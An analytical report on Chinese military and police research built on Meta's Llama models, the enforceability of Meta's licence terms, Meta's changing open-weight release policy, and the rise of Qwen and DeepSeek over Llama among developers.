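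Reward is the number of points the agent earns under rules that the researchers wrote. Suppose an agent gets ten points for surviving an engagement and loses one for each wasted action. Cutting its wasted actions from four to two would raise its reward by a third, from 6 to 8, without making the aircraft any safer. Cheung says that AVIC's agent took fewer ineffective actions and also jammed more successfully, so its gain probably didn't come only from wasting fewer actions. But the researchers' simulation determined how the enemy behaved, and a real opponent would adapt in ways the simulation may leave out.

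Press accounts of what is probably the same study went much further. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, based on a South China Morning Post report, describes an article on the same subject from the same journal and month. It attributes the work to the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed China's J-20 stealth fighter, and Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”* confirms that the Chengdu institute belongs to AVIC. It also calls the system the first publicly disclosed case of a language model integrated directly into a weapon and says the system outperforms seasoned human experts.

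Both outlets add that the work is still experimental, which is hard to reconcile with describing it as an integrated weapon. One claimed advantage is that the system can make up to ten decisions a second, while a person makes one or two. Ordinary software has been faster than people for decades, so this comparison doesn't show what the language model contributed. The Decoder also reports that the training material included classified combat logs and manuals. If so, the most valuable input was Chinese data, which the researchers could have used with any capable base model.

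At a systems engineering conference in August 2024, NORINCO researchers proposed using language models such as Llama 2, including the version with 70 billion weights, for computer-generated forces, the units that software controls in a military simulation. These units have traditionally followed fixed rules, which trainees can learn to predict. The language models would read the simulated situation, choose decisions that suit the mission, and write varied scripts for the units to follow. Cheung describes the system's expected benefits but gives no measured result. Cheung also found researchers using people's ratings of a model's output to make simulated forces behave more realistically.

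Simulation is a sensible place to try an unreliable model, because a foolish decision by a simulated tank company makes the exercise a little worse but hurts nobody. The larger danger is that the company behaves plausibly but wrongly. Llama was trained mostly on public text from the internet, which contains a great deal of commentary on how the US Army fights and much less on how its units actually decide under pressure. Chinese officers who trained against such an opponent could become very good at tactics that don't work against real US units. NORINCO would need to compare the simulated units with records of real exercises to check for this.

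### Police work

Cheung draws on two articles about policing. The first appeared in the trade journal *China Security and Protection* in June 2024. It is probably the paper Pomfret and Pang describe, which is about using Llama to process large amounts of data and support police decisions. The second appeared in the *Journal of Zhejiang Police College* that August and drew on the experience of police in Yueqing.

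For everyday clerical work, a model reads an incident report, extracts the important details, writes a summary and categorizes the event, which leaves officers more time for emergencies. Language models were already fairly good at this in 2024, and police can check a summary against the original report. Cheung also describes a more ambitious use, in which a model combines social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to predict where police should focus. Mistakes in these predictions are harder to notice. If a model wrongly marks someone as a risk, officers may watch that person more closely, find more to record, and take the new records as confirmation.

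Llama had drawbacks for both purposes. Its Chinese was weak, and Chinese researchers complained that it missed cultural context, which matters in witness statements and disputes between neighbours. The technology in the Yueqing work was also still being tested. Cheung places the police and air-combat work under a heading that calls Llama-based models "deployed", but the text beneath it describes a police application under study and an air-combat simulation. The Yueqing work is still the closest of these projects to everyday use, because it grew out of a police force's own experiments and its clerical tasks need no new equipment.

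### Published papers as evidence of use

These articles are good evidence of who was interested in Llama, because authors sign them with their institutions' names and editors connected to the PLA or the police accepted several of them. They are also evidence that small teams could adapt the model for specialised work, although hobbyists and students around the world had already shown this.

Zhang and colleagues did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not answer Reuters's questions. Haver cautions that such sources do not necessarily reflect official PLA policy, and that developers have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Even a working system gives no advantage until officers trust it, keep its information current and make better decisions with it, and none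 of the articles tested whether officers did so. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews in June that experts still considered the extent of China's military AI unclear, despite public displays of drones and robot dogs.

Published papers are also a biased sample of this work. A team whose fine-tuned model performed no better than the original has little to publish, so published results overstate how often such projects work. But a PLA unit with a Llama-based system that gave it a real advantage would have every reason to keep it secret, so the published articles may be the ones nobody thought worth classifying. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The few known Llama papers and the gains they report are therefore poor evidence of how much the PLA used the model or benefited from it.

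Publication delay adds to the problem. The military news tool built on ChatGLM2-6B appeared in a 2025 journal issue, about two years after Tsinghua released that model. A researcher who started using Llama 3.1 in the summer of 2024 might not have published until well into 2025. Haver judges that by then the PLA was very likely already adopting DeepSeek's models.

Purchase records are better evidence of use because they show that some part of the military was willing to pay. Haver found records suggesting that the PLA and the arms industry had bought generative AI for open-source and technical intelligence. But a buyer may describe a task without naming a model, and a unit can download free weights onto its own computers without buying anything.

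## Meta's licence and its policy responses

Meta's terms for Llama 2 forbid military use, so AVIC researchers violated them by using the model to study air combat. Meta had almost no way to detect or stop such work. After the ChatBIT reports, the company condemned the PLA's use of Llama and gave the US military and a growing list of allies permission to use it. It later withheld the weights of its newest models for a few months, then resumed publishing weights.

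### The terms

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bars users from using the model, or allowing others to use it, for activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. The first examples listed are "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to US arms-export rules. Meta used the same wording for Llama 3 and kept it in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

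ChatBIT's developers intended it for military intelligence, which Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits. But they almost certainly built it on the first Llama model, and Meta introduced the policy only with Llama 2. The first model had a separate research licence, which bound people who got the model from Meta. Anyone who used the leaked files had not agreed to any terms. Meta was therefore probably citing the wrong document when it responded to questions about ChatBIT by pointing to its acceptable use policy.

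The policy doesn't mention policing. It forbids processing sensitive personal data without the rights and consents the law requires, but Chinese law gives the police wide powers to collect data. A police force that used Llama 2 to summarise incident reports probably broke none of the policy's terms.

The other important term required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the rule in 2025. It does not apply to companies that pass the threshold after a model's release. The rule protected Meta's business and had little to do with security. In 2023 it would have covered Tencent, whose WeChat app had about 1.3 billion users. Fortune read it as a way to lock out rivals and mentioned ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The rule would not have covered DeepSeek, which was founded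 the same month Llama 2 was released, or the Academy of Military Science, because neither had any users.

### What enforcement would take

To enforce the military ban against a PLA institute, Meta would have to detect the use, establish who was responsible, find a court with jurisdiction over them, and obtain an effective remedy.

Detection is already very difficult. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models. It has to rely on tips, and its policies give an email address for them. Like most leading developers, Meta said little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. ChatBIT became known because its makers named Llama in a journal article, and Reuters reported it only about five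 months later. Engineers can sometimes recognise a fine-tuned Llama from its answers, but they would need to question it first, and outsiders cannot do that with an offline military chatbot.

The ChatBIT article named six authors, so Meta knew who they were, but it is harder to say which of them were bound by its licence. A licence binds whoever accepts it, and that may have been a graduate student in Beijing who passed the files on to military colleagues. People can also get copies without dealing with Meta. For example, anyone can download *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, another company's converted version of Meta's latest open-weight model, from Unsloth's page. If an institute never accepted the terms, Meta cannot easily sue it for breach of contract. Meta could try a copyright claim, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them rather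 than a person writing them.

Meta's Llama licences require disputes to be heard in California courts. A PLA academy belongs to a foreign state, and US law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits. The law makes an exception for commercial activity, and Meta could argue that accepting a software licence counts. But fine-tuning a free model for an army's intelligence analysts is hard to describe as commercial activity. If Meta sued in China instead, it would need a Chinese court to order the Chinese army to stop using an American model.

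Even if Meta won in court, the academy could ignore the judgment with almost no consequences. Meta's licence lets it terminate the agreement and require the user to delete the model, but nobody outside the academy could verify the deletion. Damages would probably be small because Meta gave the model away, and US law protects a foreign state's military property from seizure. The Beijing Institute of Technology has more to lose because its staff publish abroad and use foreign services, but Meta announced no legal action against it or any other institution involved.

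The same terms work much better on firms that have lawyers and assets in the United States. Meta's FAQ explains whether someone who lives in the EU may use certain Llama models for an employer elsewhere, and whether an electricity company may use Llama to run a city's grid (it may not). Such answers are mostly needed by people who intend to comply. A Chinese company listed in New York or selling cloud services abroad also has reason to follow the licence, because Meta could sue it and foreign customers may ask what its product contains. The licence can therefore help keep Llama out of products that such companies sell openly, but it can't stop a military institute from running the model on its own machines.

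Until November 2024, Meta's ban on military use thus restricted US defence contractors more than Chinese ones. Lockheed Martin, which Meta could sue, needed permission to use Llama for military work, while AVIC used it without permission.

### From "unauthorized" to permission for allies

Meta first responded in the Reuters report of 1 November 2024. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized" and contrary to the acceptable use policy.

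*Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a second statement, in which Meta called the alleged role of a single "outdated" American model "irrelevant". The company argued that China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies.

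Meta fairly described ChatBIT's base model as "outdated", but Llama 3.1 was only three months old at the time, and the same researchers could have downloaded it from a public site. Meta had a better argument about Chinese models, which have since become the strongest open-weight models available.

On 4 November Meta opened Llama to the US military. Nick Clegg (2024), then its president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US government agencies working on defence and national security, and the companies supporting them, could use the models. He named fourteen partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning it to help plan operations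 and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. ChatBIT's makers had listed planning only as something to explore later.

Clegg mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming them. Pastor's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* cites a Bloomberg report that the permission also covered the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States under the Five Eyes arrangement. In September 2025 Meta extended the permission to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

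Meta made these changes as exceptions to its general ban on military use, which was still in the Llama 4 policy of 2025, five months after Clegg's announcement. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits their intended use, and promises to consider each request separately. Meta therefore decides which armed forces may use Llama, but its decision affects only those that would comply with a refusal.

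Pastor presents the November change as a response to ChatBIT. Meyer thinks this unlikely, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days. Clegg's examples support Meyer, since they describe work already under way. Meta (2024) had also told the Commerce Department in March that US government departments were building tools on Llama 2, although it said these were for efficiency and public services. The ChatBIT story may have affected the timing or wording of the announcement, but Meta must have begun planning it earlier.

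### Did an open Llama make the United States safer?

Clegg argued that a global open standard for AI models would emerge, as Linux and Android had for operating systems, whether or not the United States took part. That standard would be built into infrastructure, manufacturing and finance around the world, so he thought it would be better for the United States and other democracies if it was American. He had made the same argument to the Commerce Department in March 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024), Meta warned that if Washington restricted the sharing of models, technology from other countries could become the norm.

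Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones even though Washington had not stopped Meta from publishing. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Chinese labs still pulled ahead. Freedom to publish was not enough to keep Meta in front, because it also needed better models.

Linux is also a doubtful comparison. A company that has used Linux for years owns a lot of software that depends on it, but it can often replace one language model with another by changing some settings and rerunning its tests. This helps explain how quickly Llama lost its position. Anyone can also use an open standard, whichever country leads its development. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology, for example, built later versions of its Kylin operating system on Linux.

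Critics in Congress worried about Chinese access. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Reuters report by calling for export controls to keep American AI "out of China's hands". Allowing Lockheed Martin to use Llama did not restrict that access. In his post, Clegg didn't mention ChatBIT or propose any limit on who could download the models.

They may still be wrong about what Meta could have done. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Pomfret and Pang that he didn't see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar", because its best scientists work so closely with American ones. Such collaboration explains the spread of ideas better than the spread of weights, since a company can keep a file private even if its scientists attend the same conferences as everyone else. But by November 2024 the Llama files were already in China, and Meta could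 not have retrieved them by changing its terms.

The permission removed a restriction that in practice had constrained only the users who respected it. This benefited US security, though probably only modestly. Clegg gave no figures for the time or money Llama saved, and American agencies could also buy closed models.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

Sarah Wynn-Williams made a more serious accusation on 9 April 2025, when she testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. She had worked at Facebook, as Meta was then called, from 2011 to 2017 and had become its director of global public policy. She told the senators that in 2015 the company began briefing Chinese Communist Party officials on emerging technologies, including AI, to help China outcompete American companies. By her account, Facebook was trying to win access to the Chinese market. She said one could draw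 a "straight line" from those briefings to the reports of Chinese military AI built on Llama.

Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had been open about wanting to offer services in China, that the press had covered this for a decade, and that the company did not operate its services there. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Wynn-Williams had just published *Careless People*, a memoir highly critical of the company, and Meta had obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting it.

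Facebook courted China in those years. Zuckerberg answered questions in Mandarin at Tsinghua University in 2014, and his efforts to get the site unblocked were well known. It is harder to establish what the company told Chinese officials in private, and Meta's general denial doesn't settle the question. Wynn-Williams was in a position to know about meetings up to 2017, so her account of them deserves some weight.

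Her position at the company gives her no special knowledge of ChatBIT. She left more than five years before Meta released the first Llama, so the briefings she knew about cannot have included its weights or design. The ChatBIT team didn't need a briefing either, since they could get the model themselves and methods for fine-tuning it were public. Supporting the "straight line" would require evidence that specific information passed from Facebook to Chinese officials and then to the people who built the chatbot, and no such evidence is public.

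The weaker claim that Facebook's briefings helped persuade Chinese officials that AI was important could be true. But those officials had plenty of other reasons to think so, including the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over one of the world's best Go players. The simplest explanation of how Llama reached Chinese military researchers is still that they downloaded it after Meta published it or someone leaked it.

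### What Meta opened and what it kept closed

Meta's release policy changed direction twice in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Date | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Public | No military use; separate licence above 700 million users |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | – |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Public | No military use; separate agreement for large hosting companies |
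| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Closed | – |

Meta continued its earlier approach with Llama 4, but it announced a much larger version called Behemoth and did not release it that year. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta later released Muse Spark as a closed model. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised at the launch that the Muse family would also include open models. The article also notes that the Llama models had received a middling reception.

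The promised models began to appear in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted the US government to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Zuckerberg also published an essay of more than 6,000 words on Meta's philosophy. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had asked Washington for help against large-scale distillation of their models.

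Muse Glimmer's licence matters more for military use than its size. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, which mainly requires anyone who redistributes the software to keep certain notices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. A PLA institute could fine-tune Muse Glimmer for intelligence work without breaking this licence, whatever US export law might require. Meta said in 2024 that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized, but that no longer holds for every model it publishes.

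The ban returned in October with Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that the model's licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have had more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months also need a separate agreement with Meta. Meta made the model from Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model launched in August, and added safety training because users would run it without the protections built into Meta's own services.

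Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wanted people to be free to run advanced models wherever they liked, including at home. The whole model has 816 billion weights and fits on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. A military laboratory could run it the same way, with no outside connection. The laboratory's reasons for preferring it to a Chinese model would depend on the task. In Meta's own comparison, which Riley summarises, three Chinese models did better than Muse Spark Open on a coding test, but Muse Spark Open beat every rival listed at choosing and using software tools.

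Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. "Security" could refer to Chinese military use or, just as easily, to criminals using the model to break into computers.

The timing gives little support to the idea that ChatBIT drove Meta's decisions. Meta published Llama 4 five months after the Reuters report, when political pressure over Chinese use was still fresh, and it resumed open releases in 2026 although the PLA could still download them. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta closed its models to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, then reopened some when the cost of running AI surged and business customers wanted more control. This commercial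 explanation is an outside analyst's reading, but it accounts for both the closure and the reopening, whereas concern about the PLA would explain only the closure.

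## How Chinese AI labs used US open models, and how the flow reversed

When Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026, its strongest open-weight competitors were Chinese labs that had learned a good deal from Llama. Chinese developers had trained published models' weights further, copied their designs and trained new weights, and used the methods and code that the models' developers described. How much this saved them varied greatly by approach. By the end of 2023 most of the leading Chinese labs were training their own weights. By 2025 far more people were building new models on Alibaba's Qwen than on Llama.

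### Further training of US weights

An early example is the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project, in which Cui and colleagues improved the first Llama's Chinese. They attributed Llama's popularity among researchers to its ability to compete with GPT-3 with far fewer weights. Starting from Llama saved them almost all the computing needed to train a comparable model from scratch. Even one pass over their largest text collection would take less than 3% of the GPU-hours Meta had used to pre-train the 13-billion-parameter model.

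The project also depended on Meta. The research licence kept the team from publishing a complete modified Llama, so it published a LoRA update that users had to combine with their own copies of Meta's weights. The team also had to wait for Meta to release a better base model. It later repeated the work with Llama 2 and Llama 3.

DeepSeek used Llama differently in January 2025, when its own stronger model, R1, helped train Meta's weaker ones. DeepSeek had just published R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. It then fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions generated while training R1. Four were Qwen models, and the other two were Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

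DeepSeek still saved a lot by not pre-training the smaller models itself. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to pre-train the 70-billion-weight Llama. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and it used each one twice, its fine-tuning took 8 billion tokens, or about 1/1,900 as many as Meta used.

But DeepSeek could have left Llama out. In its own tests, the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while the 70-billion-weight Llama version solved 70.0%. The Llama version did better on graduate-level science questions, by 65.2% to 62.1%, so a Chinese base model less than half the size was about as good overall. The Qwen version was also more popular, with 24.7 million downloads by May 2026 compared with 4.6 million for the Llama version, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026),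 a study of how widely people use open language models. DeepSeek probably gained publicity from the Llama versions, since many developers already had software set up for Llama, but it gained no new capability.

DeepSeek trained R1 from its own V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3 model. Only the smaller, distilled versions of R1 were built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, but some accounts confuse them with R1. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists R1 itself as built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

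### The dispute over Yi

01.AI, a Beijing company founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, released Yi-34B in November 2023. Within days an American developer, Eric Hartford, pointed out that the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations that the weights fill in) was the same as Llama's except for the names of two components. 01.AI replied that its engineers had renamed them during experiments and forgotten to change them back, and it restored Llama's names.

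01.AI trained Yi's weights from scratch on about 3.1 trillion tokens, although many people thought Yi was a disguised Llama. The public files are consistent with training from scratch, because Yi's layers are 7,168 numbers wide and no Llama model has layers of that width, so Llama's weights would not fit. In February 2024, the New York Times used Yi as an example of how China's AI depended on American technology. The research group EleutherAI published a rebuttal the next month and was right on its main point, that Yi's weights were not Llama's.

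Copying the architecture therefore did not reduce the pre-training 01.AI had to do. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, training Yi took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as training the 13-billion-parameter Llama. Copying did spare the company some of the experiments that developers run to find a design that trains reliably. Such experiments can be expensive, as Meta's were for the first Llama, but much of Meta's spending on them presumably went on choosing data and training settings, which 01.AI had to do for itself. Because Yi shared Llama's design, software written for Llama could also run Yi almost immediately.

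01.AI should have credited Meta from the start, but calling the design American is harder to defend, because Meta had assembled it from ideas that others had published. Cui and colleagues name three: a way of scaling numbers before each layer, the mathematical function SwiGLU, and rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of words. SwiGLU came from a researcher at Google, and rotary embeddings from Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen.

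Other Chinese labs followed Llama's design and acknowledged it. Alibaba credited Llama's approach in its September 2023 technical report on the first Qwen models. DeepSeek's first language model, described in January 2024, largely kept Llama's layout, but within months DeepSeek moved to a substantially different design of its own. In July 2025, anonymous researchers accused Huawei of building one of its Pangu models from the weights of another Chinese company, Alibaba, but Huawei denied it.

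### Published methods and code

A lab can also benefit from American work without using an American model. Many Chinese labs train with PyTorch, a software library that began at Meta. In its first Qwen report, Alibaba mentions FlashAttention, a program by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere that speeds up training by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. Its developers trained a small GPT-2 model about three times as fast with it. Chinese labs got that speed for free, while writing and testing equivalent code would have taken skilled engineers months.

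Published results can save a competitor even more. Touvron and colleagues reported that their smallest Llama model, with 7 billion weights, was still improving after a trillion tokens of training. At the time, many developers would have stopped much earlier and used the computing power to train a larger model. Meta used tens of thousands of GPU-hours on that run, and a competitor could learn the result by reading the paper. The competitor still had to find a trillion tokens of good text and pay for its own training.

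Chinese labs now publish methods that American ones use. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs among open models. These models are divided into many parts and use only a few for each token, which makes them cheaper to run. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Luong also credits DeepSeek with making written-out reasoning more popular, although OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. DeepSeek's larger contribution to reasoning models was to explain publicly how it had trained R1.

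### How Qwen and DeepSeek replaced Llama

Most open models appear on Hugging Face, which counts downloads and lets uploaders of derivatives (models made by modifying another model) name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand used these records to track about 1,500 of the main language models. In its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face later counted 4.7 times as many derivatives of Qwen as of Llama.

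| Date | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Downloads since November 2023 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million |
| February 2026 | Share of that month's new derivatives | 69% | 11% |
| March 2026 | Downloads since November 2023 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million |
| Summer 2026 | All derivatives | 151,448 | about 32,000 |

Llama peaked as a base in August 2024, just after Llama 3.1 came out, when 44% of new derivatives were built on Meta's models. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead to June 2024, which seems too early, because they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam and Meta's peak came two months later. They also trace the change to Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, which is more convincing. The Decoder, reporting a Stanford University analysis, notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek dominated uploads of fine-tuned models from January 2025. By September 2025, 63%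 of new fine-tuned models had a Chinese base.

Qwen and DeepSeek replaced Llama in different uses. Alibaba publishes many small Qwen models that people can fine-tune cheaply, while DeepSeek's best-known models are too large for most people to alter. DeepSeek had 47% of the downloads of models with more than 250 billion weights. It also did well on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Meta's share of the text that open models processed there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used open models. Meta had no model in that group by August, though some people were surely still using Llama.

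A broader count shows a smaller Chinese lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. More than half of downloads went to models from individuals and international online groups, many of whom had adapted a company's model. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% for the year to March 2026.

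### What the counts miss

The exact number of Qwen derivatives is uncertain. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged with Qwen's name was included. In August, when Hugging Face's stricter count had reached about 151,000, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which covers Hugging Face's report of 30 November, puts the number above 170,000. Download figures also differ. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), from Tencent's technology news desk 腾讯科技, cites Hugging Face's summer report for a figure of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads, while Fortune gives Alibaba more than 3 billion in six months. It is much safer to compare Qwen with Llama within one count than to compare totals from different counts.

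Many downloads are automated. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests repeatedly download a small, outdated Meta model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this problem, they count only one download per user per day, and only in the first year after a model's release. Downloads can also be undercounted, because if a company downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers, the site records one download.

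Chinese users are especially hard to count because Hugging Face has been difficult to reach from mainland China since 2023, and many developers there use mirror sites or ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba. The published totals therefore reflect worldwide preferences much better than Chinese ones.

Derivative counts also depend on people naming the base model, and someone with a reason to hide it can leave it out.

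The totals also mostly reflect small models, since those with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. When they divided the models into seven size classes in May 2026, an American model was the most downloaded in four. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found a similar split in a smaller sample. It matched Llama and Qwen models of similar size on one leaderboard and counted the models people had made from each. At 3 billion weights Qwen led by 207 to 55, but at 7 to 8 billion Llama led by 287 to 33. The leaderboard closed in early 2025, so it missed most of Qwen's rise, but Llama clearly kept a following where it had a good model of a convenient size.

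### American companies on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the findings of their investigation into how US companies use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee also names the home-rental company Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash as subjects. The committees concluded that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese models widely and that this use is hard to track.

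Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so an investigator looking for payments to Alibaba would find none. Meta likewise had no sales record that could have revealed ChatBIT.

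Anysphere went further and put a Chinese model inside its main product. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' finding that the company built Composer 2, its flagship model, on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Composer 2 is nearly the reverse of Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, since an American company specialised Chinese weights for its own customers. A count of derivatives on Hugging Face would miss it.

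DoorDash's evidence shows that the company used Chinese models widely but did not depend on them much. Its engineers had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, a low threshold for a company its size. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The House Select Committee on China nevertheless headlined its announcement with a claim that China wants US companies "addicted" to its models.

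The committees called the three companies illustrative, and three examples are too few to show how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees also cited a 41% Chinese share of downloads on the leading site for open models. That matches Hugging Face's figure, which covers downloads worldwide, so it is weak evidence about American companies in particular. The finding of wide use is plausible, but its extent is uncertain.

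The finding that American companies lacked a competitive domestic alternative has better support. In the ranking the committees used, the highest American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Price also matters. In a software engineering test described by 凤凰网科技, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A company with thousands of such tasks a day has an obvious reason to choose GLM-5.3.

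Chinese models are also attractive because their licences are often permissive. 腾讯科技 counted 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights released in 2026, and 81% of them had one of two standard licences that allow commercial use and modification. Only 29% of American models that size did. Another 41% of the American models had the developer's own terms, which a company's lawyers have to read, and 30% stated no licence.

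American developers also build on Chinese models. According to 腾讯科技, most of the US open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were derived from Chinese models. That count includes compressed copies and conversions for particular chips. Two of the busiest publishers, Nvidia and AMD, sell chips and want popular models to run well on them, so a conversion of a DeepSeek model for AMD hardware doesn't show that AMD lacked a model of its own to build on. Original American models in that size range included Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

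In July 2025 the American company Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which it made by fine-tuning one Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, on solutions from another, DeepSeek's R1.

### What Chinese developers still take from US releases

Scientific papers give some idea of which models Chinese researchers use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose. Of these single-family papers from the first half of 2026, an estimated 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model and 15.0% used one from elsewhere, after adjustment for differences such as research field. For those with no observed link to China, the figures were 9.2% and 18.5%.

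Compared with other researchers, Chinese researchers use foreign open-weight models only a little less often and Chinese ones four times as often. The 15% figure overstates their use of American models because it includes European ones such as Mistral. It also doesn't show that they needed those models. A researcher may choose Llama over Qwen because earlier studies used Llama, which makes the results easier to compare.

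Few papers use the newest American releases. Worldwide, 1.9% of single-family papers in 2026 used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss, compared with 8.6% for Llama and 22.0% for Qwen. Publication takes time, so these figures probably understate current use, and the shares among Chinese authors may differ. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning came out in August. 凤凰网科技 reports 2.44 million downloads worldwide, including an unknown number from China. Amazon's Ergo came out four days ago, too recently for developers to have published much work built on it.

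Of these, gpt-oss-120b may be the most likely to attract Chinese users with limited hardware, because it runs on a single large GPU. Lambert and Brand found that six months after its release, it had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model in its size class had at the same age. Since February 2026, those users have also been able to download a Qwen model with 122 billion weights. If OpenAI withdrew gpt-oss, they would lose a good model but could try the Qwen model, which is about the same size.

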